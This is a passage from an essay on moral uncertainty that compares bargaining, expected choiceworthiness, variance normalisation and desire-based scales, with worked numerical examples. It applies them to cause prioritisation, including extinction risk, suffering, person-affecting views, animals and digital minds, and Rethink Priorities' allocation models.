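The methods can also depend on how we count theories. Suppose the donor's humans-only utilitarianism is two theories with 0.2 credence each, which differ about future people. Neither is now the favourite theory, so the donor should fund the hens. Gustafsson cites a rule that counts two versions as one theory only if the agent is certain never to face a choice where they conflict. MacAskill objects that someone might be almost certain that the badly off deserve extra weight, but unsure exactly how much. Each precise version might then have less credence than plain utilitarianism, which would win. Gustafsson replies that an arbitrary number in a theory is a weakness, so this bias towards plain utilitarianism may be justified.

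Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid the problem in bargaining by raising each theory's gain to the power of that theory's credence before multiplying. Splitting a theory into two identical halves then makes no difference. Without these powers, splitting a theory can change which deal wins. Suppose one deal gives two theories gains of 5 and 5, and another gives them 4 and 6. The products are 25 and 24, so the first deal wins. If we split the second theory and count its gain twice, the products are 125 and 144, so the second deal wins.

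### Splitting a budget

Many donors who are unsure between causes divide their money, as Karnofsky considered doing. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend this with the case of Jane, who wants to give away her fortune. She has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar to deworming is worth five times as much as a dollar to soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse is true. If we put both theories on the same scale, moving 1% of the money from soup kitchens to deworming adds 4 units of value on the first theory and subtracts 4 on the second. The expected gain is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8, so under MEC Jane should give everything to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should split the money 60 to 40.

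Under Moral Marketplace Theory, a representative of each moral theory receives a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's credence in that theory, and can spend it or trade. Jane's representatives have nothing to offer each other, so each spends their own share. This split is the disagreement point, and the agent departs from it only when a trade would help.

In another case, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. One representative would pay for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the two would cancel out. Both think malaria nets do some good. If f, c and m are the shares of the money spent on fertility, contraception and malaria, the scores are

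Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

An even split between fertility and contraception scores 0 on both theories. Spending everything on malaria scores 3 on both, and the product of those scores, 9, is the highest available, so the representatives agree to it.

The account also limits the influence of an improbable theory. Suppose George is confident that he may spend his savings on a car, but has 10% credence in Peter Singer's view that he must give them to charity. The Singer representative can't persuade the other to give anything up, because they have nothing to trade. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that George may give away everything, or give only a tenth and put the rest towards the car. Similarly, a religion on which souls are astronomically valuable gets only the share of the budget that matches the agent's credence in it.

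But this approach gives a share of resources to every theory in which the agent has some credence. Someone with 0.1% credence in the view that it is good to set cats on fire would give that view's representative 0.1% of the budget, and the other representatives might have to pay to prevent the fires. To avoid this, the agent needs either no credence in such views or a rule about which representatives may trade, and the scores alone don't supply that rule.

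Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have a different worry about using bargaining to justify splitting. If value is proportional to spending, a 60 to 40 split has the same expected value on each theory as a lottery with a 60% chance of giving the whole budget to the first cause and a 40% chance of giving it all to the second. The Nash method therefore ranks the two options equally. Most people who like to split their donations would not be as happy to gamble the whole sum, so the method doesn't capture what they want from splitting.

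### Compromises that no theory ranks first

Jill, the doctor who should prescribe the drug she knows isn't best, is in what philosophers call a Jackson case. My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option fail in the moral version of this case, because an agent who follows either one can only choose options that some theory ranks first.

Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flooding mine with 10 giraffes in shaft A and 20 canaries in shaft B. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others. If the agent blocks neither shaft, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. If the agent partly blocks both, none survive. The agent gives equal credence to Singer's view, on which the animals count equally, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary counts for a quarter as much as a giraffe.

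| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

The Borda count ties the first three options, but bargaining does better. The shafts can't be shared out like money, so Kaczmarek and colleagues use a lottery in which each representative's chance of deciding equals the credence in their theory. Without a deal, the lottery is equally likely to block A or B, which is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither is worth 18 and 9, so both representatives agree to it. Kaczmarek and colleagues score this option at 16 and 8, which doesn't match their numbers of animals, but the representatives would still agree to it.

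Under MEC, blocking neither is best on the two most obvious scales. If a giraffe has the same value on both views, as in the table, blocking neither has the highest average, at 13.5. If a canary has the same value on both, we multiply Kagan's scores by 4, and blocking neither again has the highest average, at 27. But blocking B is best if we multiply Kagan's scores by less than 1/2, and blocking A is best if we multiply them by more than 8.

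Bargaining doesn't require a scale factor, but in this case it selects the same option as MEC does with one. The deal gains 3 units on Singer's view and 1.5 on Kagan's. If we multiply Kagan's scores by 2, so that both theories gain equally, MEC also favours blocking neither, by 18 to 15. If credences are equal and lotteries between the options are available, any Nash solution that gives both theories a gain is also best under MEC on the scale that makes those gains equal. So bargaining derives an exchange rate from the disagreement point, and we need a reason to think that the disagreement point is a good source for it.

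Bargaining also rules out some compromises that look sensible. If blocking neither saved only 5 giraffes and 9 canaries, it would be worth 14 to one representative and 7.25 to the other, and both would prefer the coin toss.

When there are only two options, often neither is a compromise. Suppose an agent has 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% credence that they shouldn't. The lottery then gives the agent a 10% chance of pushing him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether this is acceptable. One finds it plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to choose whatever the lottery is most likely to select. When theories conflict over two options, this is the same as My Favourite Option, and it ignores the stakes.

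### One choice or a whole plan

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that bargaining also depends on how many decisions we consider together. Jenny has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to fund work on extinction risk or help for homeless people. She is equally torn between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality, with these scores:

| | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
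|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If she considers all four combinations together, the representatives agree to let two die and fund extinction risk, because each gets their way on the choice they care about more. If she takes the decisions separately, the representatives have nothing to trade, and she tosses a coin for each decision. The expected score is then 0 on both theories, instead of 9.

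Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that an agent's options are the plans they can decide on now. Jenny can decide on both choices at once, so she should. But she couldn't have done this if she had learned about the second choice only after making the first. Two agents with the same credences will also get different recommendations if one is better at planning.

### Gustafsson's sequence

Gustafsson turns a problem of this kind into an objection to all methods without comparisons. Suppose you are equally torn between two theories, and are about to read a new argument that will raise your credence in one of them to 60%. You don't know which. You will then face one of these choices:

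| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If the argument favours theory 1: up | 5 | 1 |
| If the argument favours theory 1: down | 4 | 4 |
| If the argument favours theory 2: up | 1 | 5 |
| If the argument favours theory 2: down | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, you should go up in either case, since up is best on whichever theory you now find more plausible. The same goes for My Favourite Option, the Borda count, and the range and variance rules if we apply them only to the options at hand. But if theory 1 is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it. Always going up then has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always going down has a value of 4. These values are the same if theory 2 is true. So you know in advance that any of these methods will lead you to a plan that is worse on both theories.

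In the first version of Gustafsson's case, the choice you face depends on which argument you read, which may seem odd. In his second version, a separate random event determines the choice, and the recommended plan still does worse on both theories, by 5.3 to 6.

Bargaining has the same problem if the representatives meet after you read the argument. Each choice has only two options, so they settle for a lottery with a 60% chance of going up. On either theory, the expected value of doing this is 3.64, still less than 4. If they meet beforehand, they can agree always to go down.

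One might therefore make a plan at the start and stick to it. Gustafsson objects that this means ignoring new moral evidence, and that there is no reason to give one moment special authority over later ones. He thinks a good method shouldn't make your choice depend on options you can no longer reach. If the method also doesn't compare theories, it can use only the facts that two theories conflict and that one is slightly more credible, so it has to recommend going up.

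MEC avoids the trap with any fixed scale factor. If we multiply theory 2's scores by k, MEC recommends going up in the first choice only if k is below 1/2 and in the second only if k is above 2, and no k satisfies both conditions. A variance rule that fixes one scale for every decision avoids the trap for the same reason, although Gustafsson finds it implausible that what you should do now depends on probabilities you assigned long ago.

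He concludes that MEC may still be the best method, even if its exchange rates are arbitrary. This is a strong reason to use the same scale factor throughout a series of decisions, but it doesn't help in choosing the factor, since k = 1/1,000 avoids the trap as well as k = 1 does.

### Can we do without theories?

Jennifer Carr proposed in 2020 that an agent could maximise expected value without comparing theories by dividing its credence between hypotheses about how valuable its options really are, rather than between the theories themselves. Each hypothesis is a guess about the same thing, the values given by whichever moral theory is correct, so the agent never has to convert one theory's units into another's.

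Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison*, accepts that this works once the hypotheses share a unit, but asks how an agent could be justified in giving them one. He imagines someone who is unsure whether to eat fish because Singer and the philosopher W. D. Ross would disagree about it. This person finds one set of values in a blog post by Singer and another in an old manuscript by Ross. Even if they forget about the theories and consider only the numbers, they have no reason to think Singer's 5 means the same as Ross's 5.

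Aboodi thinks Carr's approach can work when the uncertainty comes from a person's own conflicting intuitions. Inti wants to eat a fish. If animal suffering is negligible, as it seems to her, eating it is worth 1 and leaving it is worth −1. But she suspects this intuition is a prejudice. If she sets it aside, eating the fish is worth −6, and leaving it is still worth −1 because her disappointment would be just as bad. If she gives the two hypotheses equal credence, eating the fish averages −2.5 and leaving it averages −1, so she should leave it. Inti can compare the hypotheses because she built both herself around the same disappointment, which serves as a reference point. Her case therefore shows when a comparison is justified, but not how to avoid one.

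### How much would you want it?

Makins suggests taking the common scale from the agent's desires. Where MEC uses the value a theory assigns to an option, he would use how much the agent desires the option, supposing that the theory is true. The agent then weights these desires by credence in each theory and adds them up, as under MEC.

In the lottery winner's case, the charity led by 990 on the impartial view and trailed by 20 on the family view. Makins would let the winner's other concerns affect these numbers. Suppose the winner is fond of their relatives and so, even when imagining that the impartial view is true, prefers the charity by only 30 units of desire. When imagining that the family view is true, they prefer the relatives by 25. The charity then scores 0.4 × 30 = 12 and the relatives score 0.6 × 25 = 15, so the winner gives the money to the relatives.

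This works even for the Ten Commandments, because someone can imagine that lying is forbidden and ask how much they would then want to avoid it. It also makes swamping less common, because even if a theory's stakes are astronomical, it isn't irrational to care about them less than that. Makins is describing instrumental rationality, or how well people pursue their ends, and he accepts that we might still criticise those ends morally.

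The philosopher Richard Bradley doubts that we can compare desires in this way. He thinks a supposition is a standpoint from which we evaluate options, so we can compare options within one standpoint but not across two. Makins replies that people compare across suppositions all the time, as when someone wants to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains. That example is easier than the moral one, because the person's tastes stay the same whatever the weather. Supposing that a different moral theory is true may change the standard they use to judge how much anything matters.

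Even if the comparison makes sense, it is unclear how much it settles. A second lottery winner could have the same credences but prefer the charity by 60 units if the impartial view were true. The case for the charity would then be worth 24 units, enough for this winner to give it the money. In terms of the original scores, the first winner's desires set k at about 41 and the second's at about 21, on either side of the reversal point of 33. Makins's approach gives k a definite value for each winner, but that value reflects the winner's own desires, and neither winner has a reason to think the other is wrong.

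That is enough for someone who knows what they want and needs help acting on it, but not for someone who wants to do what is right and asks how much they should care if the impartial view is true. For the second person, Makins has turned the scale problem into a question about how strong their desires should be. They can't answer it without knowing how the moral stakes compare, because their desires are supposed to follow those stakes.

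The difficulty is clearest for an agent whose desires someone else designed. In the elephant case, an engineer could build a machine whose desire to spare the human is equally strong whichever theory it supposes to be true. This sets k at 1, and at even credences the machine spares the elephants. A machine whose desire to spare the elephants is equally strong on both suppositions has a k of 4 and spares the human. Both follow Makins's rule. Asking either machine how much it wants each outcome would only reveal what the engineer chose, so the answer can't give the engineer a reason for that choice.

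If the machine acquired its desires through training, perhaps nobody chose k. The strength of its desires might depend on which option someone describes first, so that it uses human units in one conversation and elephant units in the next. It would then have no fixed exchange rate, and could follow Gustafsson's losing plan even though it maximises expected desire at every step.

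## How does the choice of scale change which risks come first?

On Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes a man called Jim, who has a nearly painless childhood, develops cancer at 23 and suffers for several months before he dies. A classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering equally, might say that Jim's life contained ten times as much happiness as suffering. A weak negative utilitarian, who gives happiness some value but cares much more about suffering, might point out that Jim was sometimes in so much pain that he wanted to be dead, and say that it contained ten times as much suffering as happiness.

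We can put this disagreement into numbers in two ways:

| | Jim's happiness | Jim's suffering | His life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | 10 | −1 | 9 |
| Negative utilitarianism, if the theories agree about happiness | 10 | −100 | −90 |
| Negative utilitarianism, if the theories agree about suffering | 0.1 | −1 | −0.9 |

With a credence of 1/2 in each theory, Jim's life is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40.5 if the theories agree about happiness, and 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−0.9) = 4.05 if they agree about suffering. So a person with these credences can conclude either that Jim's life was bad overall or that it was good.

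### Preventing extinction or reducing suffering

The same calculation applies to every future life that resembles Jim's, so it also affects whether we should try to prevent human extinction. If we multiply the last row of the table by k, Jim's life is worth 4.5 − 0.45k, which is positive when k is less than 10. The value of k is 1 if we assume the theories agree about suffering, and 100 if we assume they agree about happiness.

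Suppose the future will probably happen anyway and will consist of lives like Jim's. One project would raise the chance that it happens by one percentage point. Another would reduce the suffering in it by 1%. For every hundred lives in that future, the two projects are worth:

| k | Making the future more likely | Reducing its suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.05 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 100 | −40.5 | 50.5 |

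Preventing extinction comes first if k is below about 4.2. Between 4.2 and 10 it is still worth doing, but reducing suffering does more good. Above 10, preventing extinction makes things worse.

The reasons behind a person's doubts may favour one value of k. Someone who comes to think that extreme pain is far worse than they had realised should probably hold the value of happiness fixed, while someone who comes to doubt that making contented people happier matters much should hold the value of suffering fixed. As with Ursula's change of mind about acts and omissions, both people end up with the same ranking of options and gambles.

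Holding happiness fixed has an odd consequence, though. Suppose that on the negative view suffering counts for a million times as much, relative to happiness, as it does on the classical view. Jim's suffering then scores −1,000,000, and at even credences his life is worth about −500,000. But on strict negative utilitarianism happiness has no value, so we can't use it as the unit. We have to hold suffering fixed, and Jim's life is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4. The negative view would therefore outweigh the classical view if happiness counted for almost nothing, but not if it counted for exactly nothing. This is some reason to hold suffering fixed for both versions of the negative view.

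### Three views of the best future

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) make a similar argument about suffering in *No Easy Eutopia*, part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series. They ask how hard it would be to reach a future nearly as good as the best one humanity could achieve. The answer depends on whether value has an upper limit, so they consider someone with equal credence in three forms of utilitarianism. The first sets no limit on value in either direction, the second sets both an upper and a lower limit, and the third sets the same upper limit as the second but no lower limit.

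They compare four futures. Humanity would reach the best feasible future only if things went exceptionally well. In a "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people live at any time, all happy and free, and animals and artificial beings suffer very little. The other two futures are extinction and the worst feasible future.

| | Worst future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
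| No limits | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Both limits | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Upper limit only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

Common-sense utopia scores so low on the first view because it would use only a tiny part of the reachable universe. On the other two views, its value is already most of the way to the upper limit.

The person has to choose between a safety-focused option and an upside-focused one:

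| | Best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

On the view with no limits, safety is worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or about 0.05, and upside is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. On the view with both limits, safety is worth 0.77 and upside 0.6. On the view with only an upper limit, safety is again worth 0.77, but upside is worth 0.7 − 0.1 × 10,000 = −999.3.

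If all three views agree about the gap between extinction and the best future, we can average these scores as they stand. Safety then scores about 0.53 and upside about −333, far worse than certain extinction. Nearly all of the upside score comes from the figure of −10,000. Even with a credence of only 1 in 5,000 in the view with no lower limit, the person should choose safety, if the remaining credence is divided equally between the other two views.

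Moorhouse and MacAskill call this way of setting the scale "entirely arbitrary". Their alternative is to compare the views in pairs:

1. The view with no limits and the view with only an upper limit rank all choices between bad outcomes in the same way. If we keep lowering the upper limit, the second view approaches strict negative utilitarianism, which plausibly agrees with ordinary utilitarianism about how bad suffering is. So the worst future should score −10,000 on both views, and we multiply all the first view's scores by 10,000.
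2. The two views with an upper limit agree about every choice between good futures, and any reason for putting the limit in a particular place applies equally to both. So the best future should score 1 on both, and we leave their scores alone.

Safety is now worth (500.9 + 0.77 + 0.77)/3, or about 167, and upside is worth (6,000 + 0.6 − 999.3)/3, or about 1,667. The person should choose upside, even if they have only 9% credence in the view with no limits, as long as the rest is again divided equally between the other two views.

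The pairwise scale is also attractive in this example because it makes the three views nearly agree about a good future of modest size. Common-sense utopia scores 1, 0.8 and 0.8 on them, and they disagree mainly about how much better a vast future would be. But this depends on the illustrative figures. Moorhouse and MacAskill note elsewhere in the essay that if value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal civilisation spread across the whole Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible. Common-sense utopia would then score far less than 0.0001.

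### How much depends on the prior?

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider three statistical rules. One fixes the gap between the worst future and extinction, another fixes the gap between the worst and best futures, and the third equalises variance. They report that equalising variance makes the options look about equally attractive, with safety slightly ahead.

The variance result depends on how likely each future is in the distribution used to measure the spread. They use "some fixed prior distribution over outcomes", and leave its weights to an accompanying spreadsheet. We can see how much the weights matter by trying several sets:

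| What the views share | Safety | Upside |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Gap between the worst and best futures | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Variance, with all four futures equally likely | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Variance, with a 1% chance of the worst future | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Variance, with a 0.1% chance of the worst future | 0.63 | −0.09 |
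| The pairwise comparisons | 167 | 1,667 |

In the fifth and sixth rows, the best future has a 20% chance, common-sense utopia has a 40% chance, and extinction has the remaining probability. A 1% chance of the worst future reproduces the narrow win for safety that Moorhouse and MacAskill report, though other weights could too.

To see why that chance matters so much, let q be the prior probability of the worst future. On the view with only an upper limit, the standard deviation is almost exactly 10,000 × √(q(1 − q)), because the other three scores are tiny by comparison. The upside option's 10% chance of the worst future costs 1,000 points on this view. After we divide by the standard deviation, the cost is

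0.1/√(q(1 − q))

A 10% chance of the worst future counts against an option by about 0.23 if the prior probability of that future, q, is 25%, by 1 if q is 1%, and by 3.2 if q is 0.1%. The penalty grows as the worst future becomes rarer in the prior, which is hard to defend as a judgement about how bad that future would be.

We could avoid choosing a prior by equalising the views' variance over the two available options. Safety then comes first because two of the three views favour it. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this approach because rules that consider only the available options can lead to cycles.

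They tentatively conclude that the gap between extinction and the best future should count for more on the view with no limits than on the other two, because both variance normalisation and the pairwise method give this result. But with four equally likely futures, variance normalisation makes the gap only 11% larger than on the view with both limits, while the pairwise method makes it 10,000 times larger.

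### When the universe turns out to be bigger

The other statistical rules hold the gap between two extreme futures fixed. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this gap depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the view with no limits, this made the best feasible future over a billion times better. If we keep that future's score at 1, every other score on that view has to shrink. Common-sense utopia would fall from 0.0001 to less than 0.0000000000001, while its score on the views with an upper limit would stay at 0.8.

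Someone deciding how to help a known number of people would then have to give the view with no limits less than a billionth of its previous weight, just because they had read some astronomy. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this absurd. The objection is strong because the astronomy doesn't change how much good the person can do for those people and isn't evidence against the view.

The pairwise method has the opposite result. The score for the best future becomes a billion times higher on the view with no limits, and the worst future becomes a billion times worse on both views without a lower limit. The view with both limits then has almost no effect on choices that could change the whole future. This is easier to accept, because more is at stake on the other two views if the universe is larger, but it makes swamping worse.

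Variance normalisation avoids the objection only if the prior stays the same after the discovery. A person in 1900 would have needed a prior that already allowed for a universe a billion times larger, and this possibility would have reduced the weight of the theory with no upper limit from the start. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a version of this worry in a footnote. If each theory's influence had to be divided among possible worlds before anyone knew which one was actual, the influence of a theory with no upper limit would be best reserved for worlds where people could create even more value than in ours, which might leave it with very little influence here.

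### Extinction or something worse?

The safety option reduces the chance of extinction and of the worst future at once, so the example doesn't show which of these risks matters more. We can separate them by calculating the value of each step from the worst future to the best, averaged across the three views:

| | From worst future to extinction | From extinction to common-sense utopia | From common-sense utopia to best future |
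|---|---|---|---|
| Views agree about the gap between extinction and the best future | 3,334 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Equal variance, futures equally likely | 1.66 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 6,667 | 0.87 | 3,333 |

Reducing the chance of the worst future by one percentage point is the most valuable change in every row. This holds on any scale, because on all three views the worst future is at least as far below extinction as the best future is above it. The scale affects which change comes second. In the first row, replacing extinction with common-sense utopia is slightly better than replacing common-sense utopia with the best future, while in the other two rows the opposite is true.

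This doesn't mean that a donor should always work on the worst futures first, since they may be very unlikely or very hard to prevent. The argument also depends on assuming that the worst future is that bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill's series is mostly about how to make good futures better. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse explains that they left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they consider such futures very unlikely or not worth attention.

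The scale also affects whether survival is good at all. Suppose that if humanity survives, it will reach either the best future or the worst one. When the views agree about the gap between extinction and the best future, survival is worse than extinction if the chance of the worst future is more than about 1 in 3,300. On the pairwise scale, that chance must be more than a third. Moorhouse and MacAskill recognise that views with an upper limit and no lower limit may favour extinction for this reason. They add that this might not follow if aliens would settle our part of the universe in our absence and be even more likely to create a terrible future.

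### Total and person-affecting views

Reducing the risk of extinction protects people alive today as well as future generations. On a person-affecting view, only, or almost only, the benefit to people alive today counts. Rethink Priorities included such a view in its Moral Parliament Tool, which lets users assign credences to moral outlooks and see how different methods would divide a charitable budget. Under the tool's person-affecting theory, making the future thousands of times larger doesn't change the value of preventing extinction.

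Suppose there are 8 billion people alive and there will be 8 trillion more if humanity survives. A donor can either reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million or save 50,000 people from disease. In expectation, the first project saves 8,000 present lives and allows another 8 million people to exist. On a person-affecting view, saving the 50,000 is better. On the total view, if we give all lives the same value, reducing extinction risk is about 160 times better.

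The simplest common scale gives an existing person's life the same value on both views, as Riedener's constructivism would usually recommend. With a credence of p in the total view, reducing extinction risk wins when

8,000 + p × 8,000,000 > 50,000

This holds if p is above about 0.5%. But we could instead treat extinction as equally bad on both views by dividing the total view's scores by 1,001. The extinction project would then be worth 8,000 on both views, while saving the 50,000 people would be worth 50,000 on the person-affecting view and about 50 on the total view. The extinction project would come first only if p were above about 84%.

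The second scale is open to the same objection as the rules that Moorhouse and MacAskill reject. On this scale, if we discovered that the future could contain a thousand times as many people, we would have to make existing people count for a thousandth as much on the total view. The first scale is more plausible, since learning about possible future people doesn't seem to change how much a present person matters. But it leads to the swamping that Greaves and Ord described, because the threshold keeps falling as the possible future grows.

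On asymmetric person-affecting views, creating miserable people is bad but creating happy people isn't good. Suppose 1% of future lives would be miserable, and each would be as bad as a happy life is good. On an asymmetric view, the extinction project is worth 8,000 for the people it saves minus 80,000 for the miserable people it allows to exist, or −72,000. On the total view, it is worth about 7.85 million. If an existing person's life has the same value on both views, the asymmetry has little effect on the decision, because the project still beats saving 50,000 people when the donor has more than about 1.5% credence in the total view.

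### Animals and digital minds

For animals, the usual common scale holds human welfare fixed, as Karnofsky's method A does. This tends to favour very numerous species, and the result depends heavily on the lowest weight we take seriously. Rethink Priorities' Donor Compass, a quiz that recommends how to divide donations, originally offered one answer on which only humans matter and another on which animals matter much less than humans, with a shrimp given 0.1% of a human's weight. A commenter on the announcement objected that no answer covered the range between these. If weight were proportional to the number of neurons, a shrimp would have about a millionth of a human's weight. Helping shrimp would then be a thousand times less valuable than on the second answer, but not worthless.

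Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now separates the probability that an animal matters morally from how much it matters if it does. A project that helps 100 chickens, each with a 50% chance of mattering as much as a human, has the same expected value as one that helps 100 chickens that certainly matter half as much. But if the chickens in the first project don't matter, it achieves nothing, so a risk-averse person may prefer the second. Multiplying the probability by the weight also means using a human's value as the unit, which is easier to defend when the uncertainty is factual.

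The numbers could be much larger for digital minds, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think will probably far outnumber biological beings if people create them. If digital beings matter and people treat them as software, they might suffer, or die in huge numbers when people turn them off, and society could lose most of the value it might have achieved. Society could also make the opposite mistake by giving digital beings full voting rights. They could then soon hold most of the political power, and on a view where human values are especially important, almost everything worthwhile might be lost.

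Suppose we can improve the lives of either 1,000 digital minds or one human, by the same amount each. We have equal credence in the view that a digital mind matters as much as a human and the view that it matters one ten-thousandth as much.

| | 1,000 digital minds | One human |
|---|---|---|
| If a human has the same value on both views | 500.05 | 1 |
| If a digital mind has the same value on both views | 1,000 | 5,000.5 |

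The calculation favors helping the digital minds if a human is the unit, and helping the human if a digital mind is. If digital minds have no value on the second view, only the first calculation is possible, and we should help the digital minds. So a view on which they don't matter would have less influence than one on which they matter very slightly. Strict negative utilitarianism produced the same oddity in Jim's case.

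Tomasik describes a still more extreme version. Simple physical processes, such as interactions between atoms, vastly outnumber the computations that any civilisation could run. If these processes involve suffering, the world contains far more suffering than we thought, so it seems we should act as though they do. But if we instead hold the importance of atoms fixed and ask whether intelligent minds matter vastly more, the calculation implies that we should act as though minds come first.

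Digital minds can also be hard to value even when the theories have an obvious common unit. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention beings that are run for a single task and then shut down. Suppose each has a lifetime welfare of 1. Creating one is worth 1 on the total view and −4 on a view with a critical level of 5. If a unit of welfare has the same value on both views, we need more than 80% credence in the total view for creating these beings to be good. Combining a thousand of these short lives into one long life with a welfare of 1,000 would make no difference on the total view, but on the critical-level view it would change the value from −4,000 to 995. So whether we should want a future full of digital minds may depend on whether we count a thousand runs of a program as a thousand lives or as one.

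### Putting priorities through several methods

Rethink Priorities has applied several of these methods to the choice between charitable causes. In one test of the Moral Parliament Tool, it used a 2019 survey to model the views of the effective altruism community. About two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians, and a quarter of those were negative utilitarians. The delegates had to divide a budget among nine hypothetical projects on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophes.

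My Favourite Theory strongly favoured the work on global catastrophes, because the largest group of delegates valued present and future people equally. MEC divided the money between shrimp welfare and AI risk, each of which had very high stakes on some theories. Ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. Approval voting, in which each theory accepts or rejects a proposed allocation, spread the money across several causes, as did Nash bargaining and the moral marketplace.

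In another test, Rethink Priorities gave every outlook in the tool equal representation and assessed the Cassandra Fund, an imaginary project to warn the public about threats to humanity's existence. The fund did poorly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When the researchers made the benefits of success ten times larger, MEC and Nash bargaining favoured it, but approval voting still didn't. An estimate of the future's size can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so factual uncertainty can matter as much here as the choice of method.

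In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, Davis (2025) used the same tool with different credences. Depending on the method, at least 75% of the budget went to global health, to animal welfare or to global catastrophic risks. When Davis added a tenth project, which would reduce the cruellest kinds of pest control, the Borda count's results changed substantially. Davis concludes that nobody should be confident that any one of these causes is best, and takes this as a reason to diversify.

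Rethink Priorities (2026) then launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides real donations between causes with the help of a similar model. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* demonstrates the model with two outlooks that give humans the same moral weights and animals none. One outlook is neutral about risk, while the other largely ignores the most optimistic 2.5% of estimates for each fund.

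| | Risk-neutral | Sceptical of large benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity fund | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| AI safety fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell (global health) | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The donor has $10 million and has 20% credence in the risk-neutral outlook and 80% in the sceptical one. If the donor divides the money between the outlooks in proportion to credence, GiveWell gets $8 million and biosecurity gets $2 million. If the donor maximises expected choiceworthiness (MEC), biosecurity gets all $10 million.

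Rethink Priorities explains that the risk-neutral scores, at around 10³¹, overwhelm the sceptical ones, at around 10,000. This explanation holds for GiveWell, but the biosecurity fund also has an enormous negative score on the sceptical outlook. Its expected score is positive only if the donor has more than about 4.4% credence in the risk-neutral outlook. The threshold for the AI safety fund is 96%. So at 20% credence, MEC ranks biosecurity far above global health, and global health far above AI safety, although the biosecurity and AI safety funds both aim to prevent catastrophes.

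These huge scores come from effects more than 500 years away, even though the model gives them only a tenth of their full weight. On the risk-neutral outlook, the donor would have to reduce that weight to about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ before GiveWell scored as high as biosecurity. In reply to a comment on the announcement, Rethink Priorities acknowledged that giving these effects any weight above zero can change the recommendation. It limits the problem by using 14 outlooks, some of which ignore the distant future.

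Even the model's base unit can affect which project ranks first. In May 2026, Rethink Priorities gave a year of human life a weight of 1 and measured everything else against it. The current *Methodology* gives that weight to a year lived with disability instead. The change doesn't affect rankings within one outlook, but it can reverse them when values are averaged across several. Suppose preventing a year of disability is worth 0.8 of a life-year on one outlook and 0.2 on another, with equal credence in each. One project prevents 25 years of disability, and another saves 10 life-years. The first project averages 12.5 life-years, compared with 10 for the second. If the unit is a year of disability instead, the first is worth 25 and the second averages 31.25.

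The current model reduces the effect of such reversals by using six methods for combining outlooks. Each method produces a complete budget, and the model averages these budgets, weighting each by the researchers' credence in its method. MEC's enormous scores therefore can't affect more than MEC's share of the money. But this treats a dollar as the common unit for all six methods, and someone confident in MEC would have no reason to accept that.

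The table below sets each scale or method beside the risk or cause it favours in the examples above:

| Scale or method | What comes first |
|---|---|
| Classical and negative utilitarianism agree about happiness | Reducing suffering; preventing extinction does harm |
| Classical and negative utilitarianism agree about suffering | Preventing extinction |
| Forethought's three views agree about the gap between extinction and the best future | Avoiding the worst future, then extinction |
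| Forethought's pairwise comparisons | Avoiding the worst future, then reaching the best one |
| An existing life has equal value on total and person-affecting views | Preventing extinction, above 0.5% credence in the total view |
| Extinction is equally bad on total and person-affecting views | Saving existing people, below 84% credence in the total view |
| A human has equal value on both views of digital minds | Digital minds |
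| A digital mind has equal value on both views | Humans |
| My Favourite Theory, in Rethink Priorities' community model | Global catastrophes |
| MEC, in the same model | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
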